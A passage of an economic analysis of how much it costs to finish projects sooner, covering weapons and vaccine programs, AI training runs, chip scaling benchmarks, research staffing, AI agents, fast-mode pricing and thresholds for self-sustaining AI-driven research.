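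French experience suggests that testing prototypes before committing to production can also save time. *Processes of Weapon Systems Innovation* (Lofgren, 2018) describes findings that Robert Perry, a RAND analyst, presented to Congress in 1971. The French company Dassault flew a prototype of a vertical take-off fighter nine months after getting approval to start the design, with at most 30 engineers and draftsmen. European makers committed to large-scale production only once they were sure that a design worked, yet their development times were not longer. The French abandoned the vertical take-off fighter shortly after one of its two prototypes crashed, and had no production aircraft to refit or scrap. Perry warned that European firms struggled with complex electronics, which are a large part of the F-35's difficulties. His evidence supports Klein's view that rushing equipment into tests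 is much safer than rushing it into production.

### Atlas, Titan and Thor

In the 1950s the US Air Force combined overlap and parallel approaches to build long-range missiles. It began Titan in 1955 partly as insurance in case Atlas, its first intercontinental missile, failed. The two had different contractors and designs. Atlas lit all its engines on the ground because engineers were not sure they could start one at high altitude. Titan's second stage had to start in flight.

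Both missiles worked, and the Air Force deployed both. In Scherer's model, the second success would be worth nothing, so Titan's development cost was the price of insurance that the Air Force turned out not to need. But Titan could also carry a heavier load, which makes the extra cost of the parallel effort hard to calculate.

Thor, which had a shorter range, entered development in December 1955. According to Glass, engineers designed, built and tested it within two years, and the Air Force deployed it in June 1959. They saved time by using an engine and a nose cone from the Atlas program, so Thor's quick development depended partly on work already paid for under Atlas. The Army was developing a similar missile, Jupiter, at the same time.

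Schriever claimed that the quickest approach was also the cheapest. That could be true of overlap in these programs, if overlap saved more in overheads than it added in refits. The claim is harder to defend for Titan, because a sponsor in less of a hurry could have waited to see whether Atlas worked before paying for Titan.

### Operation Warp Speed

In May 2020 the US government started Operation Warp Speed, a partnership between its health and defense departments to speed up COVID-19 vaccines. It supported six main candidates, two for each of three technologies for stimulating immunity. According to GAO's *Operation Warp Speed* (2021), officials chose different technologies to reduce the risk that all the vaccines would fail.

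Spreading candidates across several technologies can raise the chance that at least one succeeds. Suppose a sponsor pays for six candidates. Each technology has a 50 percent chance of working, and each candidate has a 60 percent chance if its technology works, so each candidate has a 30 percent chance overall. If all six use one technology, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 50 percent, because all six fail if the technology does. If two use each of three technologies, the chance is about 80 percent.

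The program also relied on overlapping stages of development. Companies ran phases of their human trials at the same time, alongside animal studies, and began large-scale manufacturing before the trials ended. The government signed production contracts for all six candidates between July and November 2020, before US regulators had authorized any of them. Final-stage trials were still running in January 2021, when people were already receiving the first vaccines under emergency authorization.

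By late March 2021 American regulators had authorized three of the six vaccines, from Pfizer, Moderna and Johnson & Johnson, but not those from AstraZeneca, Novavax and Sanofi. Although Britain was already using AstraZeneca's vaccine, a buyer that had relied solely on AstraZeneca, Novavax or Sanofi would have had no vaccine to give Americans that winter.

To decide whether such spending is worthwhile, economists estimate what a pandemic costs each month in lost output, illness and deaths, and multiply it by the share that vaccination would prevent. If a pandemic costs a country $200 billion a month and vaccination would prevent half of that, each month gained is worth $100 billion. Suppose a factory costs $1 billion, each of six vaccine candidates has an even chance of success, and waiting for trial results would delay production by six months. Building all six factories at once costs $6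 billion, while building only for the successes costs $3 billion on average. The extra $3 billion saves six months, at a cost of $0.5 billion a month. Building early would still be worthwhile if the pandemic did only a hundredth as much harm.

The benefit is smaller if something other than the factory limits supply. FDAnews' *Vaccine developers face challenges in scaling up manufacturing* reports GAO's finding that one vaccine plant waited four to 12 weeks for materials that had normally shipped within a week. By December 2020 the government had given priority to 18 supply contracts for vaccine companies. Priority gets materials to a company sooner but doesn't increase the supply, so other buyers may have waited longer, and the program's budget would not include the cost to them.

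Regulators authorized the first vaccine about seven months after the program began, whereas vaccines often take around ten years to develop. The program accounts for only part of that difference. Companies had started work before then and could build on years of earlier research. The virus was also spreading so fast that trials quickly recorded enough infections to show whether a vaccine worked. Building factories early and overlapping the trials more likely saved months than years.

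### Hurried programs that failed

The US Army wanted the Division Air Defense gun (DIVAD) quickly because its existing weapons against aircraft and helicopters were inadequate. Glass reports that production began well before testing was complete. The tests then raised doubts about the gun's effectiveness, especially at long range. The government ended the program in August 1985 after buying 146 guns. By 1988 the Army had only recently chosen a different weapon, so hurrying had wasted both money and time.

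Other programs failed in part. The Air Force moved the target date for its C-5 cargo aircraft from 1972 to 1969 and shortened development to meet it. Cracks appeared in the wings in July 1969, six months after the Air Force agreed to buy a second batch, and the Air Force had to pay for an expensive modification. The Cheyenne helicopter, another hurried program of the 1960s, missed its cost, schedule and performance goals, and the Army eventually replaced it with the Apache.

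### The programs missing from the count

DIVAD is not among Glass's 14 weapons because he included only those that the military had produced and deployed. He had little choice, since records for other programs were incomplete or did not exist. A sample of only finished weapons has survivorship bias, so it cannot show whether hurrying makes a program more likely to fail.

In a hypothetical example, a government starts ten hurried programs and ten slower ones.

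| | Hurried | Slower |
|---|---|---|
| Programs finished | 6 | 9 |
| Cost of each finished program | $1.0 billion | $0.9 billion |
| Spending on each canceled program | $0.5 billion | $0.3 billion |
| Total spending per finished program | $1.33 billion | $0.93 billion |

Hurrying adds 43 percent to the cost of weapons when canceled programs are counted, but appears to add 11 percent when they are left out.

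Counting failures also reduces the time saved. Suppose hurried programs take five years and slower ones eight, and the government cancels failures after four years and replaces each with a slower program that succeeds. The average wait for a working weapon is then 7.8 years with the hurried approach and 8.4 with the slower one. The average saving is about seven months, compared with three years if only finished programs are counted.

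Lists of programs that successfully overlapped development and production, which usually include the Polaris, Minuteman and Pershing I missiles, can lead readers to underestimate the danger of overlap. Congress asked for Glass's study amid concern about DIVAD and the B-1B, a bomber whose radar-jamming system had serious problems after production began. Someone who knew only those two programs would overestimate the danger. An accurate estimate would require a list of every program the Pentagon started, including those it canceled, with the original plan for each.

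## Experiments on training time and training cost in AI

Engineers can train the same AI model again on more or fewer chips, whereas nobody can develop the F-35 a second time at a slower pace. Each training run gives one point on the time-cost curve for that computation.

### Splitting one computation across many chips

Training changes a model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, in a long series of steps. In each step, the chips process a batch of examples, such as passages of text, and calculate a gradient, which shows how to change each parameter to reduce the model's errors. They then update the parameters and start on the next batch.

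Engineers usually speed up training with data parallelism. Each chip holds a copy of the model and processes its own share of the batch, and the chips then average their gradients. If the model is too big for one chip, engineers also divide the model, for example by giving each group of chips a few of its layers.

If training scaled perfectly, finishing a run sooner would cost nothing extra. A run that takes 60 days on 1,000 chips uses 60,000 chip-days. On 2,000 chips it would take 30 days and use the same 60,000, so a company that rents by the chip-day would pay the same amount and the time-cost elasticity would be zero. Real runs scale less well because each example contributes less to training when batches are larger, and because chips in larger clusters spend more time exchanging data or standing idle.

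### The critical batch size

*An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training* (McCandlish, Kaplan and Amodei, 2018) works out how much computation larger batches waste. The gradient from one batch is only an estimate of the gradient over all the data. When the batch is very small, the estimate is mostly noise, so doubling the batch makes each step almost twice as useful. Two very large random batches would give nearly the same gradient, so doubling the batch at that size doubles the computation per step for little gain. The shift from one case to the other happens at about the batch size where the noise in the estimate equals the signal.

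For a model trained to a given quality, this leads to two formulas:

steps = S_min × (1 + B\*/B)

examples = E_min × (1 + B/B\*)

Here B is the batch size. S_min is the smallest number of steps that can reach the target quality with any batch size, and E_min is the smallest number of examples. The critical batch size B\* is E_min divided by S_min.

Suppose the company adds chips in proportion to the batch size, so that every step takes the same time. Training time then depends on the number of steps, and cost on the number of examples. If the shortest possible time is 30 days and the lowest possible cost is $10 million, the formulas give these results.

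| Batch size | Training time | Cost | Time-cost elasticity at this point |
|---|---|---|---|
| ¼ of B\* | 150 days | $12.5 million | 0.25 |
| ½ of B\* | 90 days | $15 million | 0.5 |
| B\* | 60 days | $20 million | 1 |
| 2 × B\* | 45 days | $30 million | 2 |
| 4 × B\* | 37.5 days | $50 million | 4 |

At the critical batch size, B\*, time and cost are each twice their minimum. At four times that size, time is 1.25 times its minimum and cost is five times its minimum. The elasticity (the percentage increase in cost per 1 percent of time saved) equals the batch size divided by B\*, so above B\*, saving 1 percent of the time adds more than 1 percent to the cost. Like Teece's curve for factories, this curve has a shortest possible duration.

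The waste resembles that in Scherer's model of parallel approaches. All the examples in a batch pass through the same version of the model, so what the model learns from one example can't affect how it processes the others. Smaller batches allow more frequent updates.

McCandlish and colleagues tested the formulas on image recognition, language modeling and computer games. They trained a model for each task at many batch sizes, searched for the best step size for each batch size, and recorded how many steps and examples it took to reach a given performance. In most cases the results fitted the curve closely. The critical batch size was about 200 images for recognizing handwritten digits, 15,000 images for classifying photographs, 100,000 tokens (fragments of words) for a language model, and 3 million frames for a simplified version of the game Dota. Harder tasks had larger critical batch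 sizes, which suggests that a company training a more capable model can use more chips before training faster adds much to the cost.

The critical batch size also grows during a run. For the language model it was only about 700 tokens early in training. A company could therefore save money by starting with few chips and adding more later.

The formulas are less reliable for predicting B\* before training. McCandlish and colleagues estimated it from the noise in the gradient, and their estimates differed from the measured values by up to roughly a factor of ten. B\* also depends on the training method. Other teams had maintained efficiency with batches of 64,000 photographs, about four times the B\* that McCandlish and colleagues measured with older techniques.

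Some researchers had reported that models trained with large batches do worse on new data. If so, part of the time saved would come from accepting a worse model. Shallue and colleagues studied large batches in the same year and, according to McCandlish and colleagues, found no evidence of this problem when engineers tuned the training settings properly.

Poorly chosen training settings can add far more to the cost of a run than speeding it up does. In MLCommons' *Supplemental Results Discussion for MLPerf Training v6.0* (2026), a set of statements by companies that took part in an industry benchmark, the computer maker HPE described training a model with 405 billion parameters on a single rack of chips. The first run took 475 minutes. HPE cut this to 158 minutes by shortening the warm-up phase, and to 50 by also reducing the batch size. With a fixed number of chips, a smaller batch saves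 both time and money until the gradient becomes too noisy. The first run was far above the time-cost curve, and buying more chips would have been an expensive way to speed it up.

### Training methods that lower the curve

An optimizer is the rule that turns a gradient into a change in the parameters. The usual choice for language models is AdamW, which scales the change to each parameter separately. Muon, a newer optimizer, treats a whole matrix of parameters together and evens out the size of the change in different directions.

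Essential AI's *Practical Efficiency of Muon for Pretraining* (2025) directly measures how Muon changes the tradeoff. The company trained models with 500 million parameters at 13 batch sizes, from 128,000 to 16 million tokens, using 8 chips for the smallest batches and 128 for the largest. It plotted the time and the chips that each optimizer needed to reach the same error. Muon's curve was lower on both web text and computer code, so a team could finish sooner with the same chips or use fewer chips for the same schedule. Muon kept its advantage far above the critical batch size, at the batch sizes a hurried team would use.

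The size of the gain for the largest models is uncertain. Essential AI's largest models had four billion parameters, less than a hundredth as many as some models in current use. According to *Muon* (2025), the optimizer needs 10 to 15 percent fewer tokens than AdamW to reach the same error, but it also does extra computation in each step. *Turbo-Muon* (2025) reports that this overhead is typically 10 to 20 percent when each chip can handle only a small share of the batch. A team that needs 12 percent fewer tokens but uses 15 percent more computation per token saves nothing. The overhead shrinks when each chip processes more examples per step, because Muon's extra work doesn't depend on the batch size.

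Researchers define the critical batch size in different ways. *Convergence Bound and Critical Batch Size of Muon Optimizer* (2025) defines it as the batch size that minimizes total computation, and proves under its assumptions that such a size exists for Muon. The formulas above have no such minimum, because the number of examples needed keeps falling as the batch shrinks. If there is a minimum, using a smaller batch makes training both slower and more expensive, like stretching a project past the duration at which it costs least.

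### Chip-minutes in the MLPerf benchmark

MLPerf Training is a benchmark of how fast a computer system can train a model to a set quality, according to *Benchmark Suite Results* from MLCommons, the industry consortium that runs it. One of the benchmark's tests uses DeepSeek-V3, a language model with 671 billion parameters from the Chinese company DeepSeek. In the round published in November 2026, companies ran this test on very different numbers of chips. *谷歌第七代自研 Ironwood TPU 交卷*, a report on the Chinese technology news site IT之家, lists the times. Multiplying each time by the number of chips gives the chip-minutes used.

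| Chip | Number of chips | Minutes | Chip-minutes | Elasticity, against the row above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA GB300 | 256 | 31.96 | 8,182 | |
| | 1,024 | 8.03 | 8,223 | 0.00 |
| | 10,240 | 1.38 | 14,131 | 0.3 |
| Google Ironwood | 2,048 | 5.03 | 10,301 | |
| | 4,096 | 2.62 | 10,732 | 0.06 |
| | 8,192 | 1.70 | 13,926 | 0.6 |

Quadrupling the number of GB300 chips to about a thousand cut training time by 75 percent and added only 0.5 percent to the chip-minutes. This comparison is approximate, because Google Cloud ran the smaller cluster and NVIDIA the larger one. On Ironwood chips, doubling the cluster from 2,048 to 4,096 added 4 percent to the chip-minutes, and doubling it again added 30 percent.

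The cloud company CoreWeave's results in the previous round, in June 2026, showed a similar pattern. According to its statement in the MLCommons document, it trained the same model on 2,048, 4,096 and 8,192 GB300 chips in 5.54, 3.09 and 2.02 minutes. Quadrupling the chips made training only 2.7 times as fast and used 46 percent more chip-minutes, though CoreWeave called this "near-linear scaling efficiency". The elasticity for the last doubling was about 0.6, the same as on Google's chips.

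Even at the fast end, computation is cheap to speed up. At an assumed price of $3 an hour per GB300, the run on 1,024 chips costs about $410 and the run on 10,240 chips about $710, so finishing nearly six times sooner adds 72 percent to the cost. If the elasticities of 1 to 2 that Graves found for industrial projects held over such a large change, the same speedup would multiply the cost by 6 to 34.

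These benchmark runs are much shorter than full training runs. According to Essential AI's paper, DeepSeek used 2.788 million chip-hours to train its model, about 20,000 times as many as the benchmark run on 1,024 GB300 chips, although on older hardware. A full run might scale better than the benchmark, since the critical batch size grows during training. But a run of several months on thousands of chips will have many hardware failures, which are unlikely in a run of a few minutes.

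### Communication, failures and separate sites

DeepSeek-V3 is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token to a few of many specialized parts. Those parts are on different chips, so the chips exchange data in bursts that can collide on shared network links. NVIDIA reported overlapping almost all of these exchanges with computation, which improved performance by 8 percent. The groups of chips that handle successive layers work like an assembly line, so the slowest group holds up the others. NVIDIA also reduced the imbalance between these groups to below 1 percent, which saved another 4 percent.

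The quality of the network between chips affects the cost of faster training. In the June round, the network equipment maker Cisco reported that doubling the number of chips gave 76 to 80 percent of the ideal speedup on language models, an elasticity of about 0.5 to 0.65. Google reported 96 percent efficiency on up to 4,096 of its Ironwood chips, an elasticity of 0.06. The companies trained different models on different numbers of chips, so the network probably accounts for only part of the gap.

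Hardware failures become more frequent as a cluster grows. Suppose each chip fails once in five years on average, and any failure stops the run. With 10,000 chips, a failure happens about every 4.4 hours. If the team saves its progress every half hour and needs ten minutes to restart, it loses about 25 minutes per failure, or about a tenth of its total running time. With 100,000 chips, a failure would happen about every 26 minutes, and the run would hardly advance. The team would have to save every two minutes or so and restart within about a minute to keep the loss below a tenth.

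Some runs are now too large for one cluster. According to Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits*, Google trained Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 across several clusters. If the clusters are far apart, the links between them may slow each training step. For a model with a trillion parameters stored in two bytes each, a cluster has to send about two trillion bytes per step. A link that carries ten trillion bits a second takes 1.6 seconds to send them, which adds 8 percent to a 20-second step unless the chips can keep computing during the transfer.

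Larger batches reduce this cost because the same chips take fewer, longer steps, so the sites exchange gradients less often. A training method with a larger critical batch size therefore makes it cheaper both to use distant sites and to use more chips at one site.

### How long large runs last and what they cost

Companies have been making their training runs longer. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, examined 38 language models that were among the five largest by training computation when published. Training time for such models has grown by a factor of about 1.4 a year since 2020. At that rate, training runs would lengthen from 90 days to about 176 days in two years. Longer runs account for roughly a third of the growth in training computation since 2018.

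These longer runs are consistent with the benchmark results, which show that extra chips can train a fixed model sooner at little extra cost. Companies have mostly used extra time and extra chips together to train larger models, so frontier runs have become longer and more expensive.

The cost of a training run depends on the number of chip-hours and the price of each. At $2 per chip-hour, DeepSeek's 2.788 million chip-hours would cost about $5.6 million, and the run would take 57 days on 2,048 chips. Running 100,000 chips for six months at $3 per chip-hour would cost about $1.3 billion. These figures cover only the final run, and companies also spend heavily on the experiments that lead up to it. Essential AI calculated that trying 64 combinations of settings on a model with 3.7 billion parameters would take nearly 820,000 chip-hours, close to 30 percent of what DeepSeek used for a far larger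 model.

### Renting and buying chips

The bills above are for a company that pays only for the hours it uses. A company that buys its chips may face a very different time-cost curve. Suppose 10,000 chips cost $400 million, last four years, and take three months to finish a training run.

| | 10,000 chips for 3 months | 20,000 chips for 1.5 months | Elasticity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money needed to buy the chips | $400 million | $800 million | |
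| Cost of the run if the chips stay busy afterward | $25 million | $25 million | 0 |
| Cost of the run if the company has no other use for them | $400 million | $800 million | 1 |

If the company can keep the chips busy for all four years, the run uses one-sixteenth of the life of 10,000 chips or one thirty-second of the life of 20,000, so the cost is the same. If it has no other work for them, halving the time doubles the cost even if the computation scales perfectly. A company that can resell or rent out its chips falls between these cases.

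Large AI companies usually have other uses for their chips, such as serving customers and running experiments, so a faster training run wastes little of the chips' useful life. But they need twice the capital at the start and a place to put the chips. Renting moves the problem to the cloud provider. A provider that rents out 20,000 chips for six weeks has to find other customers for the rest of the chips' lives, so it may charge more for a short lease.

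### What a company gains by waiting

Chips and training methods improve while a run is under way. Epoch AI estimates that a dollar buys 1.35 times as much computation each year, and that better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given result to about a third each year. At these rates, the same monthly budget is about four times as effective after a year and about twice as effective after six months.

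Suppose one company starts a run in January and finishes it in December without changing its chips or methods. A rival with the same monthly budget waits until July and buys newer chips. It trains twice as effectively for six months and gets the same result on the same day for half the money. If the rival had started in April, it would have finished with a better model.

The next table shows a job that would take 24 months if the company began today, using Epoch AI's rates of improvement.

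| Wait before starting | Length of the run | Time until the model is ready | Cost, in months of cluster time |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24 months | 24 months | 24 |
| 6 months | 11.9 months | 17.9 months | 11.9 |
| 9 months | 8.4 months | 17.4 months | 8.4 |
| 12 months | 5.9 months | 17.9 months | 5.9 |
| 18 months | 2.9 months | 20.9 months | 2.9 |

Starting immediately is the slowest and most expensive choice, so it lies far above the time-cost curve. Waiting nine months lets a company finish almost as early as possible. Beyond that, the usual tradeoff returns, with longer waits delaying the finish but lowering the cost, and finishing even slightly sooner is expensive. A company that waits 12 months instead of nine gets its model about two weeks later and pays 30 percent less.

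If progress is steady, waiting brings the finish forward only for runs longer than a certain length:

longest sensible run, in years = 1 / ln(g)

where g is the yearly improvement factor. With g = 3 × 1.35 = 4.05, this is 0.71 years, or 8.6 months, which matches Epoch AI's median estimate. A run that would take three months today should start now if the company wants the model as early as possible. Waiting three months would cut its cost by 30 percent but deliver the model two months later.

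Epoch AI estimates that the limit on the length of a training run is between 6.1 and 14.2 months. On current trends, it expects frontier runs to reach the limit around May 2027, though the date could fall between August 2025 and September 2029. In a separate analysis of computing capacity, it assumed a one-year limit and expected runs to reach it around 2029. Once runs reach the limit, a company that wants more computation would have to use more chips at once, which depends on how fast it can get clusters built.

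The limit also depends on what a company can change during a run. *The Longest Training Run*, an earlier Epoch AI analysis, concluded that the best run lasts less than three months if developers can't upgrade their hardware during the run. Epoch AI now thinks developers can add new chips partway through with some engineering effort, which reduces the penalty for starting early.

Benchmark results show that waiting a few months can reduce the chip time needed to train a model. In November 2025, the most chip-efficient result on MLPerf's test for a language model with 405 billion parameters was NVIDIA's, at 10 minutes on 5,120 chips. By June 2026, CoreWeave needed 9.77 minutes on 4,096 slightly newer chips, or 22 percent fewer chip-minutes. NVIDIA also made the same GB300 chips about 1.3 times as fast on DeepSeek-V3 in three months by improving its software.

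New chips brought a larger speedup in November 2026. According to NVIDIA (2026), 1,024 of its Vera Rubin chips trained DeepSeek-V3 in 4.14 minutes, about half the time the same number of GB300 chips needed. On the other tests, the new chips were 1.4 to 1.6 times as fast. CoreWeave reported a 2.7-fold speedup on DeepSeek-V3 over GB200 chips, an earlier type. These figures exclude chip prices, so a company that pays more for the newer chips saves less money than time.

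A company that waits for better algorithms also relies on its rivals to discover them, and it has to hope that they publish their discoveries or that others can work them out. The estimate of threefold yearly progress is for the whole industry, and progress would slow if every company waited for the others.

If Anthropic kept improving its methods at the same rate during its six-week delay, a pretraining run planned for 13 weeks would take about 11.5 weeks, which would recover roughly a week and a half of the delay.

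## More researchers, more agents and more experiments at once

The training run that produces a finished model uses only a small part of an AI company's research computing. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and development computing in 2024, with 9.6 percent going to the final runs of the models it released. The share was 12.3 percent at Z.ai and 22.6 percent at MiniMax, two much smaller Chinese companies. The rest paid for experiments, artificial training data and models the companies never released.

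The OpenAI figure is approximate. Epoch AI derived it from documents that investors saw in September 2024, and had to assume that OpenAI spread part of the cost over two years. If the company spread it over three, the share would be about 8 percent. On either assumption, doubling the cost of a final run to finish it sooner would add a tenth or less to the computing bill. To get its next model much earlier, a company also has to speed up the research that comes before the run.

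Epoch AI notes that experiments need so much computing partly because companies have to test whether a method that works on a small model also works on a large one. A company with enough chips can run ten such tests at once instead of one after another. But, as in Scherer's model of parallel approaches, it then pays for some tests that an earlier success would have made unnecessary.

### The parallelization penalty

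Economists often assume that a research team's monthly progress is proportional to the number of researchers raised to a power between 0 and 1. Doubling the staff doubles progress if the exponent is 1. With an exponent of 0.5, it raises progress by only 41 percent, and the team needs four times as many people to double its progress. This shortfall, called the parallelization penalty, comes from duplicated work, the coordination burden behind Brooks's law, and ideas that depend on work a colleague hasn't finished.

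The exponent also determines the time-cost curve. Suppose 100 researchers need 24 months for a project and the exponent is 0.5.

| Researchers | Duration | Researcher-months paid for |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 24 months | 2,400 |
| 200 | 17 months | 3,400 |
| 400 | 12 months | 4,800 |
| 1,600 | 6 months | 9,600 |

Each halving of the duration doubles the cost, so the time-cost elasticity is 1. For any exponent λ,

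elasticity = (1 − λ) / λ

An exponent of 0.7 gives an elasticity of about 0.4, and an exponent of 0.3 gives 2.3. Graves found elasticities of 1 to 2 for industrial projects, which correspond to exponents between one-half and one-third.

Nobody has measured the exponent for AI research. Greenblatt and Lifland, in *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, used 0.7 for a company growing from 800 to 4,000 employees and 0.3 for one growing from 4,000 to 200,000. They chose these values by judgment, to allow for a penalty that increases with company size.

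The historical record doesn't show how large the parallelization penalty is. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, note that staff and chips at leading AI companies have each roughly tripled every year, while algorithms have become about three times as efficient. Dividing one growth rate by the other gives a return to research of 1, but that number combines the parallelization penalty with the tendency of ideas to get harder to find. A parallelization exponent of 1 fits the record as well as an exponent of 0.5 with ideas getting harder to find half as fast. A company deciding how many people to hire needs to know which exponent is right.

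Another approach uses budgets. If a company divides its spending well, each input's share of the budget equals the percentage rise in output from adding 1 percent more of it. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that researchers' pay is about a third of the cost of developing a model. Doubling the staff with the same computing would then raise output by about 26 percent. They suggest that companies could check such figures by randomly giving teams different amounts of staff and computing, or more cheaply by asking managers what they would achieve with twice as much of either. Asking managers is essentially what Mansfield and Teece did for factories and new products, and it would have the same weakness of relying on opinion.

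### Why companies bid for the same researchers

Large computing budgets make good researchers more valuable. If a company spends $5 billion a year on research computing, a researcher who saves 0.2 percent of that by choosing experiments well is worth $10 million a year to the company. A salary that looks extravagant can therefore be profitable.

But such an offer mostly moves a researcher from one company to another. The company that wins gains time while its rival loses time, and if the rival matches the offer, both pay more for the same research. Goolsbee found this effect when federal spending raised physicists' pay. Greenblatt and Lifland argue that AI companies effectively can't pay more to get employees who are faster or much better. If so, a company's spending on salaries understates how much it would gain from more talent, and the 26 percent estimate is too low.

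### What AI agents have added so far

AI agents can carry out tasks such as writing and testing code with little supervision, and a company can start a thousand of them in an afternoon. According to a chart described by Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI, the median OpenAI researcher's spending on coding agents rose from almost nothing in February 2026 to about $600 a day in late August. At that rate, 250 working days would cost $150,000, as much as many engineers earn. The chart does not show how much sooner researchers finish their work by using agents.

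Business Today's *Anthropic launches Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* reports Anthropic's statement that 1,000 agents running its Fable 5.2 model took 30 hours to convert an existing proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into a form that a computer can check. One agent would have needed more than three years if the work divided perfectly, or about 40 days if speed rose with the square root of the number of agents (an exponent of 0.5). The result fits both estimates because there is no single-agent run for comparison. The task was also unusually easy to divide, because the proof already existed and software could check each piece separately.

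Field data on ordinary programmers show how much of a productivity gain can be lost between the first task and the finished product. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on the code-sharing site GitHub and compared each one who adopted AI tools with a similarly active developer from the same week a year earlier. The table shows the combined effect of three generations of tools, from software that completes a line of code to agents that work alone.

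| Output | Level, as a multiple of what it would have been without AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Commits (bundles of saved changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests (changes submitted for review) | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

Demirer and colleagues attribute the decline to the human work that remains at each stage, such as reviewing changes. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI output and human effort, so more of one makes up only slightly for a lack of the other. For example, if a product depends equally on code and human review, doubling the code alone raises output by 21 percent, and even unlimited code raises it by only 26 percent.

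These were not randomized trials, and developers may adopt new tools when they are about to work harder anyway. The study also can't measure code quality directly. But total use of new apps did not rise in any of the four app marketplaces it covered, which makes it unlikely that the extra code was simply better. *Who is using AI to code?* (2026) found a similar gap in another sample of developers. It estimated that AI wrote 29 percent of new Python functions in the United States, and that this raised developers' contributions by 3.6 percent.

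### More copies or faster thinking

Adding copies of an agent helps only with work that the copies can do in parallel. If a problem takes ten steps and each depends on the one before, ten agents finish no sooner than one, but an agent that thinks twice as fast finishes in half the time. Thinking faster avoids the parallelization penalty, although it doesn't shorten the wait for experiments.

Customers can now pay for faster responses from AI models. On February 7, 2026, Anthropic began offering a fast mode for Claude Opus 4.6 at six times the normal price, as Willison noted. The company said the mode was 2.5 times as fast with no loss of quality, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's new Claude Fast Mode trades your wallet for speed*. The same speedup costs much less on later models. The table draws on *Claude Opus 4.8 Fast Mode*, a guide that quotes Anthropic's announcement, on a price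 list from claudefa.st, and on Franzen's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026). Prices are per million output tokens.

| Model | Standard price | Fast price | Price multiple | Time-cost elasticity at 2.5 times the speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | $25 | $150 | 6 | 2.0 |
| Opus 4.8 | $25 | $50 | 2 | 0.8 |
| Opus 5.5 | $20 | $40 | 2 | 0.8 |
| Fable 5.2 | $40 | $80 | 2 | 0.8 |

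The speed premium, the extra a buyer pays over the ordinary price to get the same thing sooner, fell from 500 percent to 100 percent within the year. These are selling prices, so they show what customers will pay for speed, not what it costs Anthropic to supply it. For the same $40, a customer can buy either a fast Opus 5.5 or a standard Fable 5.2, the more capable model.

A buyer in a hurry could instead run more copies at the standard speed. The next table compares the cost of going 2.5 times as fast each way.

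| Parallelization exponent | Copies needed | Token bill with more copies | Token bill with fast mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 3.7 | 1.5 times normal | 2 times normal |
| 0.5 | 6.25 | 2.5 times normal | 2 times normal |
| 0.3 | 21 | 8.5 times normal | 2 times normal |

Fast mode is cheaper if the exponent is below about 0.57. At the original price of six times normal, it was cheaper only below about 0.34.

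The time saved is usually smaller. According to Anthropic's documentation page *Fast mode*, the maximum speedup is 2.5 times, and the gain is mostly in how quickly the model produces text, not in how soon it starts. The time an agent spends running tests doesn't change. If an agent spends six hours of a ten-hour job writing and four running tests, fast mode cuts the job to 6.4 hours at best. The customer still pays twice as much for tokens, so the elasticity rises from 0.8 to about 1.6.

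### The slow corporation

Greenblatt and Lifland used a thought experiment to estimate what a very large supply of fast AI researchers would achieve. They imagined three companies with the same total computing power to use over different lengths of time.

| Company | Working time | Employees | Quality of researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| SlowCorp | 1 week | 800 | None better than today's median |
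| NormalCorp | 1 year | 4,000 | Like a future leading AI company |
| AutomatedCorp | 50 years | 200,000 | All world-class |

AutomatedCorp is a hypothetical company with 200,000 copies of an AI that matches the best human researcher and thinks 50 times as fast. Each copy does 50 years of thinking in one calendar year.

Greenblatt and Lifland guess that NormalCorp would need at most a tenth of its year to match everything SlowCorp achieves. The step from NormalCorp to AutomatedCorp is at least as large, so they expect it to speed up progress on algorithms by a factor of at least 10, and more likely about 20. Anyone who thinks that SlowCorp would be far slower than NormalCorp, but that AutomatedCorp would be hardly any faster, has to explain why extra labor stops helping at almost exactly the level that companies have today.

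With their exponents, NormalCorp's larger staff gives a factor of about 3 and its extra time a factor of 50, for a total of 150 if nothing else held it back. Their guess of a factor of 10 implies that they already expect the fixed supply of computing to cancel most of that gain.

One objection is that companies already balance labor against computing, much as a farmer balances inputs. A wheat farmer with a hundredth of the water would lose most of the crop, but one with a hundred times the water would gain little. Greenblatt and Lifland reply that computing for AI research has grown more than ten-million-fold in about 12 years without either labor or computing becoming useless, and that companies were never in balance because they can't buy better staff. The reply is weaker if what matters is the number of experiments on models near the largest size, because the computing needed for each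 one has grown along with the total. A week is also an unnaturally short time for people to start a project, which may exaggerate SlowCorp's disadvantage.

The thought experiment doesn't show how large the speedup would be, because both factors are guesses. Greenblatt and Lifland accept that experiments could test these guesses. For example, a company could give a team its usual computing power but a fraction of its usual staff and time, and measure how much less it discovers.

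### Does the loop sustain itself?

If AI does AI research, each better model can help build the next one. Cunningham and colleagues asked when this loop would be strong enough for progress to keep accelerating with no growth in human staff or computing. They measured capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines a model's results on many tests into one score.

In their calculation, each one-point gain in a model's score raises research productivity by some percentage. If the return to research is 1, algorithmic efficiency eventually rises by about the same percentage, and each 1 percent gain in efficiency adds about 0.065 points to the score. If one point raises research productivity by about 15 percent, it therefore leads to about one more point. Above 15 percent, each gain leads to a larger one.

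They estimate the actual figure at about 9 percent a point, compounded. Anthropic's researchers reported that AI made them four times as productive, and the company's models had gained 16 points since February 2025, when AI seemed to make little difference. Below the threshold, the loop still adds to progress. One point leads to a little over half a point more, then to about a third of a point, and so on, for a total of a little over two points.

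The threshold depends heavily on how fast algorithms are improving, and the estimates that Cunningham and colleagues list vary widely.

| Yearly gain in the efficiency of algorithms | Return to research | Gain in research output per point needed to sustain the loop |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 times | 0.8 | 18% |
| 3 times (the value they used) | 1.0 | 15% |
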